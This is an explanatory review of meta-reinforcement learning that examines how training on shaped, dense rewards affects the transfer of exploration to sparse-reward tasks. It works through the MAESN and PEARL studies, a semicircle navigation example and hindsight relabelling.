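# Reward shaping during meta-training and the transfer of exploration to sparse rewards

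## Learning to explore across tasks when rewards are sparse

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Much of what the agent can carry over to a new task is a way of exploring, or acting to gather information. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that has trained in many kitchens and, on entering a new one, opens every cabinet to find out where the food and utensils are.

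Meta-training is difficult when the tasks give reward only on success. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, so it may never succeed and never receive a reward to learn from. Researchers therefore often train the agent with a more informative reward and test it on the original one. Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, proposed this for their algorithm MAESN (model agnostic exploration with structured noise) and reported that the exploration their agents learned transferred to the sparse rewards.

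### From one task to many

At each time step in RL, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy and is usually a neural network in current work. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to a time limit. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return on one task at a time, and each task often takes millions of interactions, as Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) noted in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*.

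Meta-RL trains an agent on a distribution of tasks instead of a single task. The tasks normally share their states and actions but differ in the reward function, how the environment responds to actions, or both. In a typical example, the agent must walk to a goal whose unknown location differs between tasks. The agent isn't told which task it faces, so it has to find out by acting.

Learning then happens at two levels. Within one task, the agent goes through a series of episodes, together called a trial, and changes its behaviour based on what happens. This is called adaptation. Across tasks, an outer algorithm called the meta-learner draws tasks from the distribution, lets the agent adapt to each, and changes the agent's parameters so that it adapts better next time. This phase is called meta-training. In meta-testing, the agent adapts to unseen tasks without further changes by the meta-learner.

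The objective is expected return over tasks. In the form that Beck and colleagues use, it amounts to

J = E[ G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H) ],

where G(h) is the return of episode h in a trial of H episodes, and the expectation runs over the tasks in the distribution and over chance events within each. K is the number of free episodes at the start of a trial, whose returns do not count. With K = 0 every reward counts from the first step, and time the agent spends exploring is time it does not spend collecting reward. Bayes-optimal exploration is the behaviour that does best on this measure, averaged over the task distribution. Free episodes make riskier exploration worthwhile, since a failure in one of them costs nothing.

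Recent work uses this definition. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) maximises expected return across the task distribution. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two variants, which maximise either cumulative return over the first k attempts or return on attempt k+1 after k attempts whose return is not counted. Neither variant contains a term for exploration. Exploring improves the objective only through the return it makes possible later, and if that return never comes, the objective gives no reason to prefer one way of exploring over another.

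### Sparse, delayed and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is zero except at or very near success. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game with a reward of one at the finish and zero everywhere else. A car that finishes at step T earns a return of γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. Faster finishes therefore earn higher returns, but a car that doesn't finish earns zero however far it got.

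A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In the environments of *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, all task reward comes at the final step of an episode, which the paper calls "sparse". Rewards are often both sparse and delayed, but a game score between 0 and 100 that appears only at the end is delayed without being sparse, because it still grades every attempt. In the maze where Najar and colleagues test their agents, the reward is both sparse and delayed, since it exists only at the goal and the agent may take many steps to get there.

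A shaped or dense reward gives guidance at most steps. In navigation, the usual choice is minus the distance to the goal, which rises with every step in the right direction. The designer of such a reward has to know where the goal is. An exploration bonus requires no such knowledge, because it is extra training reward for novelty or information. It can reward the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen, or for taking actions that improve its predictions. Older exploration bonuses shrink over the course of training. Grigsby and colleagues instead use one that decays within a trial, so that an agent facing a new task still gains by going somewhere new in each successive episode. A bonus changes which behaviour scores best, so designers often fade it out before training ends.

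### Why meta-training stalls

Suppose an episode consists of twenty choices between two options, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if all twenty are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. If a meta-learner updates the agent after every 10,000 episodes, roughly one batch in a hundred would contain a reward.

The other ninety-nine batches produce no useful update. Many meta-learners use policy gradients, which take the parameter change that would make each sampled episode's actions more probable, multiply it by the episode's return, and sum the results. When every return in the batch is zero, the sum is also zero. Algorithms that learn a value estimate have the same problem, because the estimate that fits the data is zero everywhere and so gives every action the same value.

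Having many tasks does not help with this, even if they have nearly everything in common. Suppose seventeen of the twenty right answers are the same in every task and the other three vary. An agent that knew the seventeen would have only eight combinations to try in a new task, so it would succeed within eight episodes. Meta-training is meant to produce modest skills like this, but the untrained agent does not yet know the seventeen shared answers, so it still needs a million episodes on average to get its first reward. Feedback after each choice would remove the problem. A wrong answer in a two-way choice identifies the right one, so a single episode would reveal all twenty answers.

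Gupta and colleagues used shaping because tasks that are too hard to learn from scratch are also hard to solve during meta-training. Rakelly and colleagues wrote that meta-training on sparse rewards "amounts to solving many sparse reward tasks from scratch". Sparse rewards therefore make search difficult at two levels, which Beck and colleagues call exploration, the agent's search within one task, and meta-exploration, the outer algorithm's search among possible ways of exploring. Meta-exploration has to succeed first. *MetaCURE* (2020) likewise reports that informative experience is scarce in both meta-training and adaptation, and observes that earlier methods for sparse-reward tasks assumed dense rewards during meta-training.

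An agent also gets no reward for collecting information until it has learned to use it, and it cannot learn to use information it has not collected. Beck and colleagues illustrate this circularity with the robot chef, which can learn to cook only once it has found the ingredients, but has a reason to look for them only if finding them leads to a cooked meal.

How serious this problem is depends on how far random behaviour reaches. In physical tasks it does not reach far, because independent noise at each step mostly cancels out. A robot that takes 100 steps of length 0.1 in random directions typically ends up about 1 unit from its start, a distance it could cover in ten steps by walking straight. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) tested the effect by changing the distance to the goal in a small navigation task. Meta-training worked on the sparse reward alone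 when random movement was enough to find the goals. When the goals were further out, it failed unless the agent had a dense reward or used the paper's relabelling method. Packer and colleagues expect that the sparse reward would suffice even then, given unlimited training time.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering* (2023) reports the same limit with a simulated four-legged robot. All the methods it compared failed when the rewarded region around the target was too small. The experimenters then enlarged the region until it covered the robot's starting position, so every method received some reward from the beginning. This remedy leaves the reward at zero outside the region but makes the region easy to find. It also makes the task easier, so success on it is weaker evidence about exploration than success on the original task would have been.

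### Where reward enters

"Training on a shaped reward" can mean several things, because reward enters a meta-RL system in more than one place.

One role of reward is to serve as input to the agent. Since the reward function differs between tasks, the rewards an agent receives are evidence about which task it is in. The agent of Najar and colleagues takes in, at each step, the current state, its previous action, the previous reward and a marker for the end of an episode. *MELD* (Zhao, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2020) uses the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to compute a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden features of the situation, on which its policy acts. Methods such as MAESN, which adapt by taking gradient steps within the new task, use the same evidence to determine how far and in which direction the parameters move.

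These designs respond differently to a reward of zero. An agent with a belief about where the goal is can use a zero to rule out the place it has just visited, whereas a gradient step computed only from zero rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

Reward is also the objective that the meta-learner maximises, and this objective need not match the rewards the agent observes. E-RL², a variant that Beck and colleagues describe, sets the rewards of the first K episodes to zero in the outer loop only. The agent can still use those rewards as evidence but gains nothing by collecting them, which helps when an easy immediate reward would otherwise discourage exploration.

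The third place is the target for a value estimate. Many algorithms train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return that will follow from a given action in a given state. Rakelly and colleagues train their critic to match the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, and they train the actor to choose actions with high estimated returns. Because the actor is trained on the critic's estimates, changing the reward in the critic's target changes what the policy is trained to maximise without changing its observations.

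The separation is practical as well as conceptual. Rakelly and colleagues use one batch of past experience to infer the task and another to train the actor and critic, so the two batches could in principle carry different rewards for the same events. The critic is not used at meta-testing, where the agent only infers the task and acts, both in their procedure and in that of Zhao and colleagues. A reward used only by the critic can therefore rely on measurements that will be unavailable later. In an example from Beck and colleagues, a robot maker might fit its training kitchens with sensors too expensive for customers' homes. In their survey, they describe the general arrangement as dense rewards in the outer loop and sparse rewards in the inner loop.

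The three places are not completely separate. Rakelly and colleagues also use the critic's errors to train the network that summarises the agent's experience. A shaped reward can therefore influence which features of the inputs the agent learns to keep, even if the reward never appears among those inputs.

### A goal on a semicircle

Rakelly and colleagues tested exploration with a navigation problem in which a point robot moves on a plane toward a goal on the edge of a semicircle and receives reward only within a set radius of the goal. They sampled 100 goals for training and another 100 for testing, and tried reward radii of 0.2 and 0.8. In Packer and colleagues' version, the sparse reward is 1 minus the distance to the goal when that distance is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward is the negative of that distance everywhere.

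Let the semicircle have radius 1, with the robot starting at its centre, all goals equally likely, and a reward radius of 0.2. A robot standing on the arc collects reward if the goal is within 0.2 of it in a straight line, which corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin(0.1), or about 11.5 degrees, on either side. One stop therefore covers 23 of the 180 degrees, and eight stops cover the whole arc. (With a radius of 0.8, two stops would do.)

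If an episode is long enough for only one stop, a robot that picks among the eight at random succeeds with probability 1/8 per episode and takes eight episodes on average. A robot that never repeats a failed choice is equally likely to succeed on any of the eight tries, so it takes (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 episodes on average. Posterior sampling behaves much like this second robot. It draws one possible task from the belief, acts for an episode as if that task were the real one, and then updates the belief. In a longer episode, the robot can do better by walking to one end of the arc and following it, which finds the goal within a single episode along a path of at most 1 + π, or about 4.1, units. Beck and colleagues make the same comparison with a robot chef looking for a stove along a curved counter. The optimal searcher follows the counter, while posterior sampling checks one new point per episode.

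Now let the robot observe its distance d to the goal. At the start this is worthless, because every goal is exactly 1 away. But suppose the robot takes one step of length x along the diameter. If the goal lies at angle θ from that direction, the law of cosines gives

d² = 1 + x² − 2x cos θ, and so cos θ = (1 + x² − d²) / 2x.

Between 0 and 180 degrees, each cosine value corresponds to only one angle, so a single reading determines where the goal is. For example, with x = 0.1 and d² = 0.91, cos θ is 0.5 and the goal lies at 60 degrees. The robot can walk straight to the goal in its first episode, so meta-training with this reward among the inputs gives it no incentive to learn to search.

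At meta-testing, the same robot receives rewards of zero. Under the dense reward, a zero occurred only at the goal, where d = 0. Substituting d = 0 into the formula after a step of 0.1 gives cos θ = 5.05, which no angle satisfies. A neural network that has learned to approximate the formula will still produce an action, but nothing in its training determines whether that action is sensible.

Suppose instead that the robot observes only the sparse reward while the meta-learner maximises the dense one. The robot must now search during training as well, and the meta-learner gets a graded score for every attempt, including those that find nothing. However, the two rewards can favour different behaviour. Consider a single episode with time for one stop and no later episode in which to use what the robot learns. A random stop on the arc is on average about 0.93 from the goal, while the arc's centre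 of gravity, 0.64 from the start on the axis of symmetry, is on average only about 0.73 from it. The dense reward, which is minus the distance, therefore favours waiting at the centre of gravity, even though that point is never within 0.2 of any goal. The sparse reward favours the random stop, which succeeds about one time in eight. With more time or more episodes, finding the goal increases both rewards, which reduces the conflict but is not guaranteed to remove it.

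Three questions remain open to experiment and theory. The first is whether an agent trained with a distance signal explores well once its reward is zero almost everywhere. The second is when shaping is sound, meaning that the best way to explore under the shaped reward is also the best under the sparse one. A theorem exists for potential-based shaping, where the extra reward equals the discounted new value of some function minus its old value. The third is what can replace shaping when nobody can write down a suitable reward. Gupta and colleagues suggested very large sample sizes and task-agnostic exploration bonuses, and left both to future work.

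## MAESN: trained on distance, tested on success alone

The MAESN paper devotes one paragraph to its proposal to shape rewards during meta-training. Gupta and colleagues wanted agents that adapt quickly to sparse and delayed rewards, but expected meta-training on such rewards to make little progress. They thought shaping was simpler than collecting many more samples or adding an exploration bonus, so they shaped the meta-training rewards for both MAESN and the meta-learners they compared it with.

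The MAESN paper describes the shaping as "mild instrumentation" of the training setup and reports that the learned exploration carried over to sparse rewards "despite the mismatch in the reward function". How much its experiments support this claim depends on where the algorithm uses reward.

### A plan for each episode

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method that MAESN extends, known as MAML. It looks for starting parameters θ from which one or a few gradient steps lead to a good policy. On training task i, the agent runs some episodes with θ and takes a policy-gradient step,

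θᵢ′ = θ + α ∇Jᵢ(θ),

where Jᵢ is the expected return on task i and α is the step size. The agent then runs new episodes with θᵢ′, and the meta-learner changes θ to raise the sum of Jᵢ(θᵢ′) over the tasks. A starting point therefore counts as good only if a step of learning turns it into a good policy. The inner step uses REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient rule. The outer step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy.

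Finn and colleagues tested MAML on tasks that required little search. In their navigation task, a point agent had to reach a random goal in a unit square, and its reward was minus the squared distance to the goal. The agent could therefore learn which direction was better from twenty episodes that all missed the goal, but with a sparse reward it would learn nothing from them. *Enhanced Meta Reinforcement Learning using Demonstrations in Sparse Reward Environments*, a 2022 paper, concludes that when rewards are sparse, MAML is likely to fail both at adapting to a task and at improving its initial policy.

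Gupta and colleagues also pointed out that a MAML policy explores by adding independent noise to each action, so it keeps changing course within an episode. Good exploration in their tasks, however, requires committing to one place or one block for a whole episode and trying another in the next. MAESN makes this possible with a latent variable z, a short list of random numbers that the policy network receives alongside the state. One iteration of meta-training goes as follows.

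1. The meta-learner draws a batch of training tasks. Each task i has its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for the latent variable, while all tasks share the network weights θ.
2. The agent runs several episodes in each task. At the start of an episode it draws z from the normal distribution N(μᵢ, σᵢ) and keeps that value until the end.
3. The agent takes one REINFORCE step on the latent distribution, μᵢ′ = μᵢ + α ∇Jᵢ, and a similar step on σᵢ. The weights θ stay as they are.
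4. The agent runs new episodes with μᵢ′ and σᵢ′.
5. TRPO adjusts θ and every μᵢ and σᵢ to raise the total return from step 4, minus a penalty for each task whose original μᵢ and σᵢ differ from a standard normal distribution.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single latent dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). When σ is 1, the penalty is 0 for a mean of 0, 0.5 for a mean of 1, and 2 for a mean of 2.

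The penalty is there because a new task has no μᵢ of its own. At meta-testing, the agent starts from the standard normal distribution, draws a new z for each episode, and then takes gradient steps on the mean and standard deviation. Staying near the standard normal before the inner step does little harm in training, since the objective counts only the returns after that step. In a plot for block pushing, the latent distributions of different tasks overlapped before the step and separated after it.

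Gupta and colleagues also tried letting the inner step change θ, but they left this out because it made meta-training harder and did not improve adaptation. Leaving θ fixed weakens one of their arguments for the method, that an agent following the policy gradient will eventually do at least as well as one learning from scratch. An agent that adapts only its latent distribution can select among the behaviours its network already produces but cannot learn new ones.

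### Three robots and two rewards

The experiments covered three families of simulated tasks, each with 100 meta-training tasks. In block pushing, a robotic hand has to push one of several blocks to a goal. It observes the blocks and the goal but not which block to push, so a good explorer pushes a different block in each episode. In the second family, a wheeled robot has to drive to a goal that it cannot observe. In the third, a four-legged robot, the "ant", has the same problem but must also coordinate its legs to move anywhere.

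Let d be the distance to the goal, measured from the relevant block in the pushing tasks and from the robot in the other two. The training reward was −d at every step. The test reward was

−d if d ≤ ρ, and −c if d > ρ,

where the radius ρ was 0.2 for block pushing and 0.8 for the two robots, and c was a large constant. (The ant's test reward also included a constant 4 at every step.)

This test reward is sparse only outside the radius, where it gives the agent no guidance. Inside the radius, it still varies with distance to the goal and matches the training reward exactly, apart from the ant's constant. An agent that gets close enough to the goal once has the same kind of guidance as in training, so the experiments test whether it can find the region around the goal more than whether it can learn from a signal of success alone.

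The comparison included three other meta-learners, all trained on the dense reward. The first was MAML, and the second was RL², a recurrent network that takes in past states, actions and rewards. The third learned a latent space of behaviours, as MAESN does, but did not train it for fast adaptation by gradient steps. Three more agents learned each test task from scratch on the sparse reward, one with TRPO, one with REINFORCE, and one with TRPO plus the VIME exploration bonus.

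The bonus comes from Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, who train a network to predict how the environment responds to actions and keep a probability distribution over the network's weights. The agent's reward becomes

r′ = r + η · KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution),

so it earns more for experience that changes its predictions, and η sets how much more. In one of their tests, a simulated cheetah received a reward only after running more than five units forward. Agents that relied on action noise almost never got that far, and VIME did much better.

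### The results, task by task

Gupta and colleagues plotted the reward each method obtained while adapting, averaged over 100 validation tasks per family. MAESN learned faster than every alternative in all three families and ended with the highest reward, though its lead varied considerably.

MAESN's advantage was clearest on the ant, where it was the only method that adapted effectively. Random leg movements hardly move this robot, so an agent learning from scratch has to discover walking and the goal together, with no reward for walking itself. MAESN's network could already make the ant walk, and each draw of z sent the ant somewhere different. MAESN also outperformed both the earlier meta-learners and the agents learning from scratch on the wheeled robot.

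Results were much closer on block pushing. Learning from scratch was the strongest alternative and ended near MAESN's level, so MAESN's advantage there was mainly speed. An ordinary learner must therefore have been able to find the sparse reward. Across the experiments, learning from scratch often matched the older meta-learning methods in final performance. The model with a latent space but no training for fast adaptation did reasonably well at first and then improved little.

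VIME's result on block pushing is weak evidence about exploration bonuses. It scored lower than TRPO did without a bonus, but Gupta and colleagues traced this to the TRPO implementation underneath VIME, which performed poorly by itself. The bonus may also suit these tasks badly, because it rewards learning how the environment responds to actions, while the tasks within a family differ in their reward functions. A robot could therefore learn to predict its own movements perfectly without learning where the goal is. Gupta and colleagues ran VIME only as a from-scratch learner, so they did not test the remedy they had named, a bonus during meta-training.

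The from-scratch agents also never received a distance signal, while MAESN had already learned from one on 100 related tasks. The gap between them therefore reflects the benefits of both the algorithm and the extra information. The comparison with MAML separates these effects better, because both methods received the same dense reward.

### Why the first episodes carry over

MAESN's policy chooses actions from the state and z. Reward affects its behaviour only through the gradient steps, so what the agent does in a new task before its first gradient step does not depend on which reward is used. If it visited a wide range of places in its first episodes under the dense reward, it will visit the same range under the sparse one.

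Failure doesn't change this search much either, because the MAML code on which MAESN builds subtracts a fitted baseline from the returns. When every episode in a batch earns the same constant penalty, the gradient is close to zero, and the agent keeps drawing z from nearly the same distribution until an episode succeeds. It also learns nothing from its failures, like the robot on the semicircle, which picks among eight stops at random and may return to one it has already ruled out. Rakelly and colleagues later reported faster adaptation to sparse goals with an agent that updates a belief.

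RL² lacks this protection because its network receives the reward at every step. In a test task it receives the constant penalty from the start, a value that may never have occurred in training. Its weak results could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs as well as from poor exploration. MAML's policy does not observe reward, so this explanation does not apply to MAML. Plots of the agents' movements show MAESN spreading out over the range of possible goals in its first episodes and MAML covering much less of it. When the experimenters held the latent variable z fixed, the ant's range shrank, which confirms that z caused much of the spread.

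This doesn't mean that a dense reward will always produce wide exploration. Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a line, the goal is at either +1 or −1, and z determines where the robot stops. It gets one reward per episode, at its stopping point. If the network has learned to stop at z itself, the robot stops within 0.2 of a goal at +1 in 9.7% of its first episodes. In a batch of twenty such episodes, there is an 87% chance that it stops that close at least once.

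Now suppose the network has learned to stop at 0.2z instead. About 95% of first episodes end within 0.4 of the start, but the robot can still adapt well when its reward is minus the distance. Stopping to the right of the start scores higher than stopping to the left, so the gradient points right, and a large enough step moves the mean of z from 0 to 5. The robot then stops at the goal on average, with a typical miss of 0.16. Its good training score would not reveal how rarely it receives any signal under the sparse reward. That requires a z between 4 and 6, which happens about once in 32,000 episodes.

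A comparison on the project's web page, *meta explore*, suggests that the problem is real. The experimenters trained MAESN on block pushing with two shaped rewards. One depended only on the distance from the block to the goal, and the other also included the distance from the hand to the block. The denser reward led to less varied exploration, probably because episodes in which the hand moves towards the right block without touching it already score higher. The agent then no longer needs to push different blocks to get a useful gradient step. The evidence is only plotted hand movements from one task family, without test returns, but it is the study's only direct comparison of how the amount of shaping affects exploration.

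### Step sizes learned on the wrong reward

The gradient step is the part of MAESN that does depend on reward. MAESN learns a separate step size for each parameter, which Gupta and colleagues found crucial for good performance. It learns these step sizes under the dense reward during meta-training, but at meta-testing the agent applies them to gradients of the sparse reward.

The robot that stops at z shows how much this can matter. With minus the distance as reward and a goal at +1, the expected gradient for the mean is 0.68, so a step size of 1.46 moves the mean to the goal. Under a test reward of the same form as MAESN's, the gradient is about 0.096c − 0.01, where c is the penalty outside the radius. With the same step size, the mean moves by only 0.13 if c is 1, reaches the goal if c is about 7, and moves to almost 10 if c is 70. Dividing the returns by their standard deviation, a common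 precaution, makes the step nearly independent of c when c is large, but the step is then about 40% of the length needed to reach the goal.

Steps that are too short only slow adaptation, because the agent can take more of them, but steps that are too long can push the latent variable to values the network was never trained on. MAESN improved on the sparse reward in all three families, so its step sizes cannot have been badly wrong there. The results do not show how much faster MAESN would have adapted with step sizes learned on the sparse reward, or how sensitive it was to the choice of c.

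### The missing comparison

Gupta and colleagues tried meta-training on the sparse reward with the wheeled robot. According to *meta explore*, none of the methods learned anything, whereas both MAML and MAESN reached good returns when trained on the dense reward. This supports the decision to use shaping, at least for that task and that amount of training. It cannot show how much shaping hurts performance at test time, because that would require comparing the dense-trained agent on the same test tasks with one that had learned successfully from the sparse reward.

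The switch of rewards was also the main concern of one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Gupta and colleagues. The reviewer noticed that MAML slightly outperformed MAESN on the dense training reward, while MAESN did better on the sparse test reward. The reviewer argued that this did not necessarily mean MAESN explored better, since the two methods might have learned different policies. Gupta and colleagues' reply and new experiments persuaded the reviewer that the setup was reasonable, and the reviewer raised the score from 4 to 7.

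The plots of movement make exploration the more convincing explanation. Someone choosing between the two methods by their returns in meta-training would have picked MAML, which did worse when tested on the sparse reward. Validation tasks with the sparse reward are therefore necessary, even if the meta-learner never trains on them.

The same reviewer asked whether the authors had considered starting sparse-reward training from the dense-trained models. That experiment would come close to measuring how much shaping harms exploration. A dense-trained agent already reaches some goals, so it would receive some sparse reward to learn from, and any improvement in its exploration from further training would show what it had not learned from the dense reward.

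Another reviewer wondered whether MAESN had memorised its training tasks and asked for results on an entirely new one. The published curves partly address this, since they come from validation tasks, and the agent starts each one from the standard normal distribution, without any of the stored μᵢ. But the validation tasks belong to the same three families as the training tasks, so the study demonstrates transfer to a new reward and to new goals within the range used in training.

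### Other places to put the shaped reward

*Guided Meta-Policy Search* (Mendonca, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which shares four authors with MAESN, keeps shaped rewards away from the adapting agent. It first trains a separate expert policy for each training task, and these experts can learn from shaped rewards or other information that will be missing later. The meta-policy then takes its inner step by ordinary policy gradient, and meta-training scores the adapted policy by how closely it imitates the expert's actions. The inner step can therefore use the sparse reward from the beginning, which removes the mismatch in step sizes.

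Imitation also gives the meta-learner something to learn from when every episode fails. Even if the inner step changes nothing, the outer update moves the policy towards what the experts do across all the tasks, which should bring later episodes closer to the goals. Mendonca and colleagues reported that their agents adapted to sparse-reward manipulation tasks within a handful of trials, and that the method needed up to ten times fewer episodes than earlier meta-RL to learn comparable adaptation. However, someone still has to design a reward the experts can learn from, or provide human demonstrations in their place.

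Packer and colleagues accepted in 2021 that exploration strategies learned with dense rewards had transferred to sparse rewards in the earlier papers' environments. They objected that a suitable shaped reward can be laborious to design and easy to get wrong, and trained on the sparse reward itself.

MAML has continued to perform poorly on more varied tasks. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) combined it with TRPO, as the MAESN paper had, on robotic manipulation tasks including pushing, picking and opening drawers. The agent succeeded in 21.0% of attempts on its training tasks and 13.2% on held-out ones.

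Meta-training on sparse rewards, however, no longer has to fail as it did for the wheeled robot. Najar and colleagues reported in 2026 that their agent's success rate rose quickly on long-horizon tasks with sparse rewards, in both meta-training and meta-testing, while the other methods tested stayed well below it. They suggest that the agent does better because it preserves evidence from earlier exploration and uses it in later episodes, which MAESN could not do with its failures.

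## PEARL and hindsight relabelling on the semicircle task

The comparison missing from the MAESN study exists for another algorithm, PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL). In 2019, Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on the semicircle task after training it with a dense reward. In 2021, Packer and colleagues trained it in three ways: with a dense reward, with the sparse reward alone, and with the sparse reward plus hindsight relabelling, which turns failed attempts at one task into successes at another. Because the underlying algorithm stays the same, differences in the results are better evidence about shaping than a comparison between different algorithms would be.

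### A belief built from single steps

Like MAESN, PEARL conditions its policy on a latent variable z. It trains an encoder network to compute a probability distribution over z directly from experience, whereas MAESN adapts z by gradient steps.

The encoder's input, called the context, is a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The encoder maps each transition cₙ to a normal distribution with mean μₙ and standard deviation σₙ, and the belief is proportional to their product:

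q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ N(z; μ₁, σ₁) × N(z; μ₂, σ₂) × … × N(z; μ_N, σ_N).

The order of the transitions makes no difference. Rakelly and colleagues chose this form because an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify a task.

A product of normal distributions is also normal. Its precision, 1/σ², is the sum of the individual precisions, and its mean is the average of the individual means weighted by precision. Suppose z has one dimension and the agent has made 99 unrewarded steps, each of which the encoder maps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Their precisions add up to 0.99, so the belief has a standard deviation of about 1, the same as before the agent had any experience. One rewarded step then contributes a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its precision is 100, which moves the belief to a mean of 1.49 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single success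 can therefore identify the task, as a sparse-reward problem requires.

The formula works less well when the agent has not found the goal. A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly represents the belief that the goal may be anywhere on an arc except in the middle. Every transition also adds some precision, even if it carries no information. With 500 unrewarded steps instead of 99, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.45, although the agent has learned nothing about the goal. The encoder can reduce this effect by giving uninformative steps very wide distributions, but cannot remove it.

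At meta-testing, the agent starts as in MAESN, drawing one z per episode from a standard normal distribution, called the prior. After each episode, it adds the new transitions to the context, computes a new belief and draws the next z from that belief. This is posterior sampling with a learned belief instead of an exact one.

Meta-training alternates between collecting experience and updating the networks. In each training task, the agent runs several episodes with values of z drawn from its current belief and stores them in a memory, the replay buffer, that belongs to that task. For each update, the meta-learner draws recent transitions as context and a separate batch from the entire buffer to train the actor and critic. The critic's loss is

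[Q(s, a, z) − (r + V(s′, z))]²,

where Q is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, r is the reward, and V is the estimated value of the next state s′. The actor has an added incentive to keep its choices varied. Rakelly and colleagues train the encoder on the critic's errors, with a KL penalty that keeps the belief near the prior. They found that this worked better than training it to raise the actor's returns or to reconstruct states and rewards.

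None of these losses measures how well the agent explores. The actor learns to do well at the task that z represents, and exploration comes from sampling z at random. A shaped reward therefore has fewer ways to harm exploration in PEARL than in an agent that learns its whole search strategy from reward. It can still do so indirectly, by changing what z represents or how the encoder infers z from experience.

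### Five trajectories or twenty

On the semicircle task, Rakelly and colleagues reported that PEARL began adapting after an average of about five episodes. It adapted in fewer episodes than MAESN and reached a higher final return.

PEARL also needed about a million steps of meta-training, compared with about a hundred million for MAESN. This difference is little evidence about shaping, since both algorithms trained on dense rewards. It comes largely from the replay buffer, which lets PEARL learn from the same transition many times, whereas MAESN discards its data after each update. On six other robot benchmarks, PEARL used 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues note in *PEARL*, their public code for the paper, that they ran MAESN from its reference implementation.

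Five trajectories is close to the 4.5 episodes that a robot averages if it makes one stop per episode and never repeats a failed stop. But the point when an agent begins to adapt is a loose measure, and an episode may be long enough for more than one stop.

A later replication in *Linear Representation Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Instant Adaptation* (2021) gives a less favourable figure for PEARL. It followed the same procedure of training on dense rewards and testing on sparse ones. PEARL needed more than twenty test trajectories to reach its best performance, while FLAP, the method the paper proposes, did about as well with one.

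The two figures for PEARL measure different things, so both can be right. With eight possible stops, a robot that never retries a failed stop finds the goal within five episodes in 63% of tasks and within eight in all of them. A robot that ignores its failures and picks at random each time finds it within five episodes in 49% of tasks and within twenty in 93%. An agent that is still improving after twenty trajectories looks more like the second robot, as expected if the encoder makes poor use of failures. However, slow learning after the first success could cause the same delay.

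Rakelly and colleagues tested whether the randomness in z mattered by training a version of PEARL whose encoder produced a single value instead of a distribution. The only variation left was noise in the individual actions, and this version could not solve the sparse navigation task.

In principle, a deterministic agent could search well, because its encoder could output a new value of z after each failure and send the robot to different points in a fixed order. PEARL's training does not encourage this. The encoder learns to help the critic predict returns, and when the evidence is ambiguous, the value of z with the smallest prediction error is a compromise between tasks. Under a dense reward, the best behaviour for that compromise may be to wait at a point near all the goals, where the sparse reward is always zero.

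*FOCAL* (2020) found the opposite in a setting where agents learned from logged data in both training and testing, without exploring. A deterministic encoder did significantly better than a probabilistic one on a running task with varying target speeds and on a walking task with varying robot parameters. The paper attributes this partly to the agents not needing to explore. The contrast supports the explanation that the randomness in z helps PEARL by varying its first attempts, not by making tasks easier to represent.

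Posterior sampling remains slow in tasks where a good searcher could check many possibilities in one episode. *MetaCURE* tested a simulated cheetah that was rewarded only near an unknown target velocity. PEARL failed to explore effectively, while the MetaCURE agent tried the range of possible velocities in its first episode and used what it had found in the second. *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared PEARL with VariBAD, whose agent can revise its belief at every step, on a point-robot task in which the robot has to find the target within a single episode. PEARL holds z fixed for the episode, so it succeeds only if its first guess is good or its route happens to pass the target.

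Designers can also make the search easier. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2020) applied PEARL to a real robot arm that received a sparse reward while adapting. The tip of the arm could move only within a cylinder 3 cm in radius and 4 cm high, centred on the goal, so even a poor guess left it nearby.

### Which reward the encoder received

Rakelly and colleagues assumed a dense reward during meta-training "for simplicity" and suggested that task-agnostic exploration could also make training on sparse rewards easier. They did not specify whether the encoder also received the dense reward. PEARL's separate batches would allow either.

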